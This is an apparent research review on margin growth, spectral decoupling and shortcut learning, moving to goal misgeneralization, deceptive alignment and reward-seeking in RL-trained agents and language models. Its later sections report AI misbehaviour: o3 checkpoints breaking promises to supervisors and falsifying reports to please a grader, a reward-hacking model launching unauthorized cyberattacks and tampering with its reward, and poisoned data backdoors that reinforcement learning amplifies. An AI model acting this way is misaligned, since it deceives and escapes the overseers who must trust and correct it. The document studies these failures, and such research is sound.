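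"Margin" has two meanings in this debate. The theorems on late training concern the parameter-space margin, a network's output relative to its parameter norm. The input-space margin is the distance from an example to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. In a linear classifier the two coincide, because dividing the output by the length of the weight vector gives the distance to the boundary. In a nonlinear network, a large parameter-space margin guarantees only some minimum distance in input space, which can be far smaller than the largest possible distance.

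Pezeshki and colleagues estimated input-space margins by searching for small perturbations to an image that would change a network's answer. After ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network correctly classified 92.8% of unaltered test images, but only 30.1% after perturbations of size 0.05. Adding a penalty on large outputs raised accuracy on the perturbed images to 67.7%, while accuracy on the unaltered images was almost unchanged at 92.9%. The penalty therefore seems to have moved the decision boundary away from the data. The search follows gradients and can miss smaller perturbations that would change the answer, so it may overestimate the margins.

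In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that training can leave the input-space margin much smaller than necessary. Their inputs form k clusters in d dimensions, with orthogonal centres at distance √d from the origin. A two-layer ReLU network with one hidden unit per cluster can tolerate perturbations of order √d. But gradient descent on the logistic loss gives each hidden unit weights that are roughly the average of all the centres in its class. The resulting network classifies nearly every new example correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) that pushes against all the centres at once almost always makes it misclassify.

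Their synthetic experiment used k = 10 and d = 3,072. For these values, a change of length 17.5 is enough to move a cluster centre across the boundary of a perfectly averaging network. A boundary halfway between centres of opposite classes would be 39 away from each centre.

Earlier theorems showed that, on similar data, every KKT point of the margin problem is fragile in this way. Li, Pan and colleagues also trained a network to predict each point's cluster instead of its class. The loss was still cross-entropy, but this network learned each cluster centre separately and tolerated perturbations of order √d. Cross-entropy favours growing margins in both cases, so growth in the parameter-space margin does not by itself keep the boundary close to the data. All the cluster centres are reliable features here, so the result concerns fragility rather than reliance on shortcuts.

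### Two explanations with the same end point

In a linearized network with very weak weight decay, gradient starvation and margin maximization describe the same end point, the max-margin solution. Puli and colleagues point out that the starvation analysis assumes weight decay this weak. A feature starved by another is then one that gets little weight in the max-margin solution.

In nonlinear networks, starvation and margin maximization are different explanations for shortcut reliance. Starvation can hold back a core feature before the network has fitted its training data, as in the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar. Margin maximization can also select a shortcut in a network that has no difficulty learning the core feature. Reducing shortcut reliance by changing the loss does not alone establish which mechanism caused it.

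### How spectral decoupling works

The output penalty in the CIFAR-10 experiment is called spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs. Since the label is +1 or −1, the square of an output equals the square of its margin, and the loss is

Σ log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + (λ/2) Σ m_i²,

where m_i is the margin of example i.

Pezeshki and colleagues give an intuitive reason for the penalty. A network can reduce its loss on an example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the network's outputs on other examples that contain it, which increases the penalty.

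The mathematical argument uses α_i, the weight of example i in the gradient of the logistic loss. With weight decay, each α_i depends on all the others through the matrix US²Uᵀ, in which strong features count for more. With the penalty on outputs, the factor S² cancels. At the minimum, each example then satisfies its own equation,

log((1 − α_i)/α_i) = α_i/λ.

The left side is the margin m_i, because α_i = 1/(1 + exp(m_i)). Every example therefore has the same margin m*, which solves

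1/(1 + exp(m*)) = λm*.

For λ = 0.1, the common margin is 1.63, and for λ = 0.01, it is 3.36. The cancellation requires a network that can set its output for each training example independently, so the network needs at least as many parameters as there are examples.

In the numerical illustration of starvation with δ = 0.6, the response to the weaker feature is now 14.3% of the response to the stronger one, regardless of the stronger feature's strength. With the max-margin solution, it was 5.3% when that strength was 10.

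The two-feature example has too few parameters to fit examples independently, but its core feature can still give them all the same margin. With p = 0.05, equal margins require a + b = a − b, so b = 0 and a = m*, whereas ordinary logistic training leaves b at 1.47. The penalty also shrinks b quickly, eventually by a factor of e about every 22 units of time when λ = 0.1 and B is large.

If no example contradicts the shortcut, the penalty does not help this classifier. The penalty requires only that a + b = m*, and with B = 10, training from zero still gives the shortcut 99% of that sum. The core and the shortcut always occur together in such data, so they are mathematically a single feature and the penalty cannot separate them.

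### Tests of spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on a version of Colored MNIST with deliberately noisy labels, so the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. The colour predicts it about 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test set. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images.

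The penalized network had still learned the colour. On coloured images without digits, both networks scored 9.4%, as expected if they followed a colour that is usually wrong. But the ordinary network was completely confident in its answers, and the penalized one was much less so. The digit could therefore outweigh the colour in the penalized network when both were present.

This experiment is a poor test of margin growth, because the colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. Even a learner with no preference for large margins could fit those labels better by using the colour. The penalized network also ended at 70.0% training accuracy, less than the colour alone would give, so it never reached the late phase. As is usual for this benchmark, the researchers tuned all methods on the test environment.

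On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, which uses group labels during training, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%. But Pezeshki and colleagues used a variant of spectral decoupling here that penalizes the distance between an output and a target. They chose a separate target and penalty strength for each of the two classes to give the best worst-group performance.

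The targets were 0.44 for non-blond images and 2.5 for blond ones, where a positive output means "blond". Minimizing this loss separately for each class gives outputs of about −1.55 and 4.0. An image halfway between these outputs would score 1.2 and count as blond. The variant therefore shifts the boundary in favour of the rarer class, which could raise accuracy on blond men even if the network relied on gender as much as before.

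Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared several methods using the same architecture and tuning procedure for each dataset. They measured accuracy averaged equally over groups:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 80.3% | 88.6% |
| Biased MNIST | 42.0% | 41.3% |
| GQA | 44.8% | 46.9% |

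Biased MNIST has seven shortcuts at once, including background colour, texture and the digit's position. GQA consists of questions about images. The CelebA result supports the original finding but comes from a single run. The other two results suggest that the method does not generally work when there are many shortcuts.

*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) reports that spectral decoupling gained 8.5 percentage points over weight decay on data with a strong artificial feature. The gain came from a more elaborate form of the penalty after extensive tuning on the test set, and the simple form did not help.

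### Uniform margins

Puli and colleagues give an explanation for the success of spectral decoupling that does not rely on starvation. The starvation theorem assumes that training examples are nearly orthogonal. In their linear dataset, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of 101 before noise, so the theorem does not apply. Spectral decoupling still raised test accuracy from below 40% to 100%. Puli and colleagues argue that it works because it encourages uniform margins, meaning the same margin on every training example.

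Their Theorem 2 covers the case where there are more training examples than inputs. If a linear classifier gives every training example the same margin c, then with probability 1 it has a = c, b = 0 and no weight on the noise inputs. The noise inputs must add c − a − b to each majority margin and c − a + b to each minority margin. With more examples than noise weights, random inputs cannot do this exactly unless both amounts are zero, which means a = c and b = 0. The argument requires at least one training example that contradicts the shortcut.

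Puli and colleagues tested four losses that discourage large margins, an approach they call margin control. The first is spectral decoupling. The second, marg-log, adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the squared output. The third, σ-stitch, follows the logistic loss up to a threshold and its mirror image beyond it. The fourth, σ-damp, replaces the margin m in the logistic loss with m/(1 + exp(m/T)), which increases until m = 1.278T and then decreases.

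They fine-tuned pretrained networks and compared worst-group test accuracies. The table gives the range over the four losses. Just Train Twice is an established method that trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified.

| Dataset | Group labels for tuning | Ordinary training | Margin control | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 75.2% |
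| Waterbirds | Yes | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 71.7% |
| CivilComments | Yes | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 69.9% |
| CelebA | No | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% | 53.3% |
| Waterbirds | No | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% | 71.7% |
| CivilComments | No | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% | 53.4% |

Margin control beat ordinary training in every comparison, though each figure averages only two runs. The gains on CelebA are much smaller than the 43 points that Pezeshki and colleagues reported, mainly because ordinary training did better here. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary training could shift its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Ordinary training exceeded 60% on CelebA in only two of the eight settings, while training with any of the margin-control losses exceeded 70% in all eight.

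Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and strong weight decay imitate margin control by keeping margins small. Their best ordinary CelebA network came from epoch 13, when its loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. That loss corresponds to a margin of about 0.7, so the network was far from the late phase. The comparison supports keeping margins small and similar, but it doesn't isolate the effect of letting them grow after the network has fitted the data.

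Doubling every output doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so the overall size of the margins matters only through its effect on further training. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) reports better worst-group accuracy from a loss that encourages large margins for minority examples, which suggests that the difference in margins between groups matters more than their overall size.

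Margin control also used different settings for the two classes, including separate output targets for spectral decoupling and marg-log. Puli and colleagues introduced these settings because one class was much larger than the other. Part of the improvement may therefore come from shifting the boundary between the classes, as in the original CelebA experiment.

### Uniform margins with many inputs

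When a model has more parameters than training examples, many classifiers can have uniform margins, as Puli and colleagues acknowledge. With enough parameters, even the max-margin classifier has them. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) describes how every training point can become a support vector, so all the points share the smallest margin. The max-margin classifier is then the shortest weight vector that fits the labels exactly. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) notes that researchers use this equivalence because the exact-fit solution has a convenient formula.

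The same kind of formula can test margin control on Puli and colleagues' data. In a linear model trained from zero, spectral decoupling leads to the shortest weight vector that gives every example the same margin. Once the d inputs outnumber the n examples by a wide enough margin for a large-sample approximation, setting the common margin to 1 means minimizing approximately

a² + b²/B² + [n/(d − n)] × [(1 − p)(1 − a − b)² + p(1 − a + b)²].

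The last term is the squared norm that the noise weights need to make all the margins equal. For n = 1,000, p = 0.1 and B = 10, the two kinds of classifier compare as follows:

| Inputs d | Max-margin: core a, shortcut b | Accuracy on new minority examples | Uniform margins: core a, shortcut b | Accuracy on new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99, 0.09 | above 99.9% | 1, 0 | 100% |
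| 800 | 0.57, 0.62 | 46% | 1, 0 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.14, 0.75 | 4% | 0.16, 0.66 | 8% |

Making the margins equal solves the problem completely at 800 inputs. It makes almost no difference at 3,000, because the classifier can use noise to equalize the margins while still relying on the shortcut. With uniform margins, the shortcut overtakes the core at about 1,450 inputs instead of 750.

In the main linear experiment, with 300 inputs, both end points classify nearly all new examples correctly. Spectral decoupling's advantage there may therefore come from the optimizer or from faster convergence, since it reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 epochs.

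### Shortcuts under squared error

Squared error does not make margins grow indefinitely. Pezeshki and colleagues conjectured that networks trained with it are more robust because they avoid gradient starvation. Lim, Kim and Moon argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that shortcuts can dominate under squared error too.

They analyse a linear network whose inputs form clusters. Cluster k contains a share π_k of the data and has its centre at μ_k, and the centres are at right angles to one another. Let V be the average variance within the clusters. The best linear fit then gives the direction of centre k a weight of size

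w_k = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

with a positive sign for one class and a negative sign for the other.

Suppose each class has one large cluster with a share of 0.475 and one small cluster with a share of 0.025, and all centres have length 1. If V = 0.1, the weights are 0.83 for the large clusters and 0.20 for the small ones. If V = 0.001, they are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.96. The variance acts like a penalty on the weights, and when V is large, a small cluster contributes too little to the loss to offset the penalty on a large weight.

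With V = 0.1, this classifier correctly classifies about 98% of examples from the large clusters and 70% from the small ones. Equal weights would give about 94% on both but lower average accuracy from 97% to 94%, so favouring the large clusters is better for the training distribution.

This points to a different cause from the one that Puli and colleagues studied. Their core feature determines the label exactly, so the shortcut adds no information, but it does add information if the core feature is imprecise. In the two-feature example with p = 0.05 and B = 10, adding noise of variance 0.1 to both features changes the best squared-error fit from a = 1 and b = 0 to a = 0.66 and b = 0.31. This happens even with unlimited data and without memorization or margin growth.

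Lim and colleagues also proved that, as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches that of squared error. A strong penalty keeps all outputs close to zero, where every example has a weight of one half in the gradient. The best solution is then a scaled-down version of the squared-error fit. When a two-layer ReLU network separated four clusters, a penalty of λ = 1 already made the two boundaries nearly identical.

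Lim and colleagues compared cross-entropy, squared error and spectral decoupling in image experiments. With each loss, test accuracy was about 92% on Colored-MNIST, compared with more than 98% on ordinary MNIST, and about 82% on Waterbirds. They emphasize that the Waterbirds predictions matched a "shortcut label" slightly more often than the true label, about 83% of the time. But they chose the shortcut label after inspecting the network's predictions, so such a small difference is weak evidence that the shortcut dominated.

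The lack of improvement from spectral decoupling is more informative. Lim and colleagues used the plain penalty at a single strength, whereas the large gains on CelebA and Waterbirds came from extensively tuned variants with class-specific targets. This and the medical imaging result suggest that the plain penalty has a smaller effect on real images than the best-known figures imply.

The loss may also matter less than the features a network starts with. Lim and colleagues used cross-entropy to train ResNet-18 networks on cats and dogs, with the animal's colour as the shortcut. The network without pretraining relied on the colour, while the one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. Nobody appears to have published a reply or repeated the comparison.

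### A contributing cause

Margin growth is not necessary for shortcut reliance, because networks trained with squared error also rely on shortcuts, and in the two-feature example the shortcut is most dominant before the late phase begins. Margin growth is also not sufficient, because in the same example it steadily reduces the shortcut's share if at least one training point contradicts the shortcut.

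The margin can still contribute when a model can easily memorize the exceptions. The clearest case is the linear data with 800 inputs, where changing only the treatment of margins raises accuracy on new minority examples from 46% to 100%. For image and text networks, the gains of 5 to 10 points over tuned ordinary training suggest a moderate contribution at most. Some of those gains probably come from faster training or from the class-specific settings.

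An experiment could separate these effects by starting several runs from the same network, just after it has fitted its training data. One run would continue with the logistic loss. Another would use the hinge loss, so that margins stop growing once they pass its threshold but can remain unequal. A third would pull every margin in both classes towards that threshold. All the runs would share an optimizer and a learning rate, and the researchers would not use group labels for tuning.

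They would then measure how much each feature affects the output. If reliance on the shortcut rose under the logistic loss but not under the hinge loss, margin growth would be the cause. If reliance fell only when the margins became equal, unequal margins between groups would matter more than margin growth. If reliance hardly changed in any run, it would depend mainly on features learned before the late phase. Repeating the equal-margin run with class-specific targets would measure how much of the published improvement comes from shifting the boundary between classes.

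## What this implies for goal misgeneralization

A shortcut can distort a classifier's answers, and it can also become the goal an agent pursues. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. If the reward always appears alongside something else, the agent may learn to seek that instead. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which is called goal misgeneralization.

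### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left edge, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

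The success rate alone overstates how much the coin influences such an agent. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps of play. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since a coin often lies on the way to the right. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

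Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The share of levels where ignoring the coin lost reward was probably even smaller than 2%. If an agent that ignores the coin still touches about 55% of the moved ones, it misses the reward in only about 0.9% of all training levels. However, the researchers compared agents at the end of training, so it is unclear whether the moved coins displaced an early habit of running right or kept it from forming.

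Moving the coin a short distance during training can also be enough for an agent to handle coins anywhere in the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a CoinRun agent that did so after training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20%.

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. A mouse trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Generalization improved, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The cheese in these mazes was often outside the corner but still near it, so going to the corner first brought the mouse close to the cheese. How strongly examples contradict the shortcut seems to matter, as well as how often they occur.

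### Where the comparison with classifiers holds

In these experiments, the proxy goal (reaching the end of the level) corresponds to the shortcut feature, and the intended goal (getting the coin) to the core feature. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines "distinguishing" levels, which correspond to the minority group. A level is distinguishing if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) is perfect for the proxy goal but falls short of the best possible result for the intended goal by more than a set amount C. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the intended goal.

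The share of distinguishing levels in training then corresponds to p. The original CoinRun training has p = 0, like the version of the two-feature example where no amount of training reduced the shortcut's share. The jump in performance at 2% also fits the two-feature example, where a few contradicting data points changed the limit completely. With 100,000 training levels, 2% would be 2,000 different levels, far more to memorize than the roughly 240 contradicting images in Waterbirds.

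The comparison is less exact when the proxy is a means to the intended goal. In another game by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collected keys and got a reward for each chest it opened with one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A watery background only accompanies a gull, but the agent needs some keys to earn its reward, so training can't simply remove its interest in them.

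An agent may also have more than one proxy. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, but the agent walked through it all 114 times it got that far. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value being at the wall, so we can't describe the shortcut as having a share of a single decision.

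### When an agent stops failing

An agent that gets the coin in every training level has little left to learn from, much like a classifier whose shortcut has already produced large margins. As in gradient starvation, the agent may therefore never learn to represent the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs of this in a CoinRun agent's internal state. If the agent does not represent the coin, retraining the last layer could not repair it, whereas retraining repaired the Waterbirds networks because they had already learned to recognize birds.

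A recent model of training dynamics makes the comparison more precise. In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards. Let π be the share of attempts that use some strategy, L = ln(π/(1 − π)) its log-odds, and g the gap in average advantage between attempts with and without that strategy. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the log-odds then change at the rate

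dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. If g is positive and constant, then once nearly all attempts use the strategy, L grows like ln t. Margins grow in the same way under the logistic loss. But the two kinds of training differ sharply when the model is still doing the wrong thing:

| Margin m, or log-odds L of the right strategy | Weight under logistic loss | π(1 − π) in reinforcement learning |
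|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |

A classifier gets nearly the strongest possible correction from an example it confidently misclassifies, but an agent that rarely tries the right strategy gets almost no correction, because training can only reinforce what the agent does. Dividing by the spread of rewards makes rare successes count for more, but a group of attempts with no successes still gives no gradient. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states the extreme case, that a trait no attempt displays can neither rise nor fall.

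This weakens an argument that favoured displacement in classifiers, that examples contradicting the shortcut keep the gradient large until the model fits them. With constant g, a strategy that starts at 1% of attempts takes about 108/(2κηg) units of time to reach half of them, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 1,013/(2κηg). If only distinguishing levels reward the intended strategy more than the proxy, g also shrinks as those levels become rarer, which multiplies the delay caused by rare attempts.

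The update rule favours whichever successful strategy is more common at the start, even if another would earn just as much. Suppose 10% of attempts head for the end of the level, 1% head for the coin and the rest fail, and both strategies always earn full reward. By the time 99% of attempts succeed, 98.6% head for the end and only 0.4% head for the coin. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes these "rich-get-richer" effects. The calculation treats strategies as separate options, but a network's strategies share features and can help or hinder each other.

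The max-margin theorems don't cover this situation because they assume a fixed, separable dataset, and an agent produces its own data. As Langosco and colleagues note, every update to the policy also shifts the training distribution. An agent that has learned to run right, for example, rarely collects data on what happens when it turns back.

### Searching for levels that contradict the proxy

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward over the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this permits goal misgeneralization when distinguishing levels are rare enough. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that perfectly pursues the proxy loses no reward in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If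 training can produce any policy within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce this one. If the policy loses more than C in each distinguishing level, and these make up a share β of the levels after deployment, its average loss there is more than βC.

The theorem shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is, because it doesn't model which policies training tends to find. The theorem is weakest when optimization is imperfect, as it ordinarily is. A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin in 0.9% of training levels would lose less than 1% of the available reward, and a developer could easily attribute that loss to the last few unavoidable accidents.

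The alternative is to minimize regret, the gap between a policy's result in a level and the best possible result there. An adversary picks the levels where regret is largest, and the agent trains on those. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the mouse's regret by moving the cheese away from the corner. Since the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, including those it encounters after deployment.

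This guarantee assumes that the adversary can generate the relevant levels and that the reward is correct in them. In grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels. They still sometimes misgeneralized, though the more advanced methods did so less.

Training against an adversary that keeps generating new levels resembles group DRO, which lost much of its advantage when networks memorized the minority examples. The new levels make memorization harder, which may matter as much as the change of objective.

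### Do early goals persist?

In his 2022 post *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger describes two ways training might work, because he thinks there is too little evidence to choose between them. Under high path dependence, what a model learns early strongly affects what it becomes. Under low path dependence, training ends with nearly the same model whatever route it took. For each case, he asks how likely training is to produce a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later.

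In the high path-dependence case, according to the summary *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, the model acquires a proxy goal early in training. Hubinger's concern is whether further training turns the proxy into the intended goal before the model understands its training well enough to act as if it already had that goal. In the low path-dependence case, the early proxy is irrelevant, and the outcome depends on which kind of model the training process favours overall, for instance because it is simpler.

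Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, is close to the high case. It holds that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained agent is a collection of these context-dependent influences, or shards. Early shards steer the agent's behaviour, which affects what it experiences later. If an agent in a boat-racing game happens to score points by circling in a lagoon, it will circle more often and may never reach the finish line, where it could learn something else. Critics reply that if a better strategy exists, there should be a gradient towards it. Defenders answer that such a gradient need not exist if the agent never tries the strategy, and the formula for dL/dt implies the same.

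Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* instead considers which motivations would score best under the training process, and argues that training may select for these. Seeking reward is one such motivation, but the post lists several others that would do about as well. It also stresses that this outcome is far from certain, because developers can adjust training so that an aligned motivation scores nearly as well.

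Results on classifiers support both positions. In linear models trained on separable data, the early phase of training has no effect on the limit, and grokking networks replace one solution with another late in training. Both are examples of low path dependence, which does not guarantee that a model learns the intended goal. When exceptions to the shortcut are easy to memorize, the max-margin solution may itself rely on the shortcut, whatever the model learned early in training.

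Lyu and colleagues found evidence for high path dependence in leaky ReLU networks, which learned a straight decision boundary early and never left it, although a better solution existed. A linear model can also look path-dependent in any run of practical length if it converges slowly. Networks often retain a shortcut after the core feature outweighs it, so an early proxy may persist after it stops determining behaviour.

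Language models show the same mixture. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traces many safety-relevant traits of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model imitates example answers. Filtering out examples with undesirable traits often worked poorly. For two traits, using a different teacher model to rewrite the answers to certain small sets of prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts did not. An early influence can therefore be hard to remove because it is difficult to tell which data carry it.

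Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times using rewards it assigned itself. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, though the wording of the request for a rating differed between two groups of runs. The resulting models ranged from some that claimed human-like feelings to others that produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. This is strong path dependence, but in an unusual setting. Because the model set its own rewards, small random differences could reinforce themselves.

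Other results suggest that a model's final behaviour depends on both its behaviour before reinforcement learning and what the reward favours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a model's behaviour after SFT predicted its later alignment-relevant behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could greatly change how common a behaviour was. Predictions were more accurate when they took into account both a behaviour's starting prevalence and its advantage under the reward.

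In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned SFT data to teach language-model agents to call an outside tool controlled by an attacker. After SFT, the attack succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 40–98% on training-type inputs and 13–30% on held-out tests, because the tool gave correct answers and calling it earned more reward than the agents' own attempts. The early stage introduced the behaviour and later reward amplified it, which neither position in the debate would have predicted on its own.

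### Late shifts towards the grader

The clearest evidence about how goals shift within one training run comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused run that included no safety training. It examined whether the model was doing what its users and developers wanted or what it believed the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, would reward. Behaviour can't show which goal the model is following when both lead to the same action.

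To change the model's beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and another party, such as users, preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies' coding styles follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is sensitive to the grader in particular. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, this sensitivity trended upward, whereas the results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little.

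The same method worked for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to finish the job. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
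| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The trend was weaker on two of the four main coding evaluations. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or remembering them more often, and found none sufficient.

The result may not hold for every model. In the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 are different models with different training histories, so the project doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it is evidence that such training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

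Reward-seeking reverses the usual roles of the intended goal and the shortcut. The grader's judgement determines every reward, so it is the core feature during training, and what the developers intended is the shortcut because it only correlates with that judgement. Wherever the grader errs, the resulting examples push the model away from the intended goal. A late phase that displaced every unreliable predictor of reward in favour of the reliable one would therefore favour reward-seeking over the intended goal.

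Deliberately flawed training environments have this effect. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version that had learned to cheat on its tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference in one coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a larger model trained on 80 environments with known loopholes. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its reward, although its developers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode.

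Researchers have begun to model which training pressures cause such shifts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it was very rare at first, provided training is diverse enough. This leads to the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

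These studies measure rewards and how often behaviours occur, but none reports a margin relative to parameter norm. The gap in log-odds in the o3 experiments compares two fine-tuned models, so it is not the margin of a training example. The shift towards the grader happened late in a training run, but there is no evidence that margin maximization caused it, and o3 was presumably still failing some of its training tasks at that point.

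### Training and testing agents

The remedy with the best experimental support is to add training situations in which the proxy and the intended goal conflict. In CoinRun, a small share of these was enough. The maze results suggest that the conflicts should be large, and the reward must be correct when they occur. For agents, some attempts must also pursue the intended goal, which may require demonstrations or a better starting point. Adding variety is not enough if it leaves the proxy and the reward linked. Moving the coin breaks the link between the coin and the wall, but adding more kinds of task with flawed graders still leaves reward linked to the graders' errors.

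Training longer is a poor remedy by itself. If no training situation separates the two goals, nothing corrects the agent, and if the reward favours the wrong goal, further training can make the problem worse. Even when some levels separate the goals well, the experiments described here don't show whether the proxy would fade, because none followed an agent past full training reward. A developer who hopes it will fade should save checkpoints and test them, since the o3 checkpoints and Zhang's backdoors both changed substantially during reinforcement learning.

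Tests for a retained proxy have to vary the proxy and the intended goal separately. Langosco and colleagues did this by removing the coin from images and making the wall permeable, and Højmark and colleagues used contrasting documents to do the same for beliefs about the grader. Moving the coin is a weak test without a baseline, because an agent that ignores coins still picks up many of them. It also helps to make the proxy stronger than it was in training, because a retained proxy may not affect behavior if the intended goal outweighs it.

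Relying on the agent to notice the conflict is risky. Trinh and Nguyen let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask triggered requests only after the agent had made mistakes.
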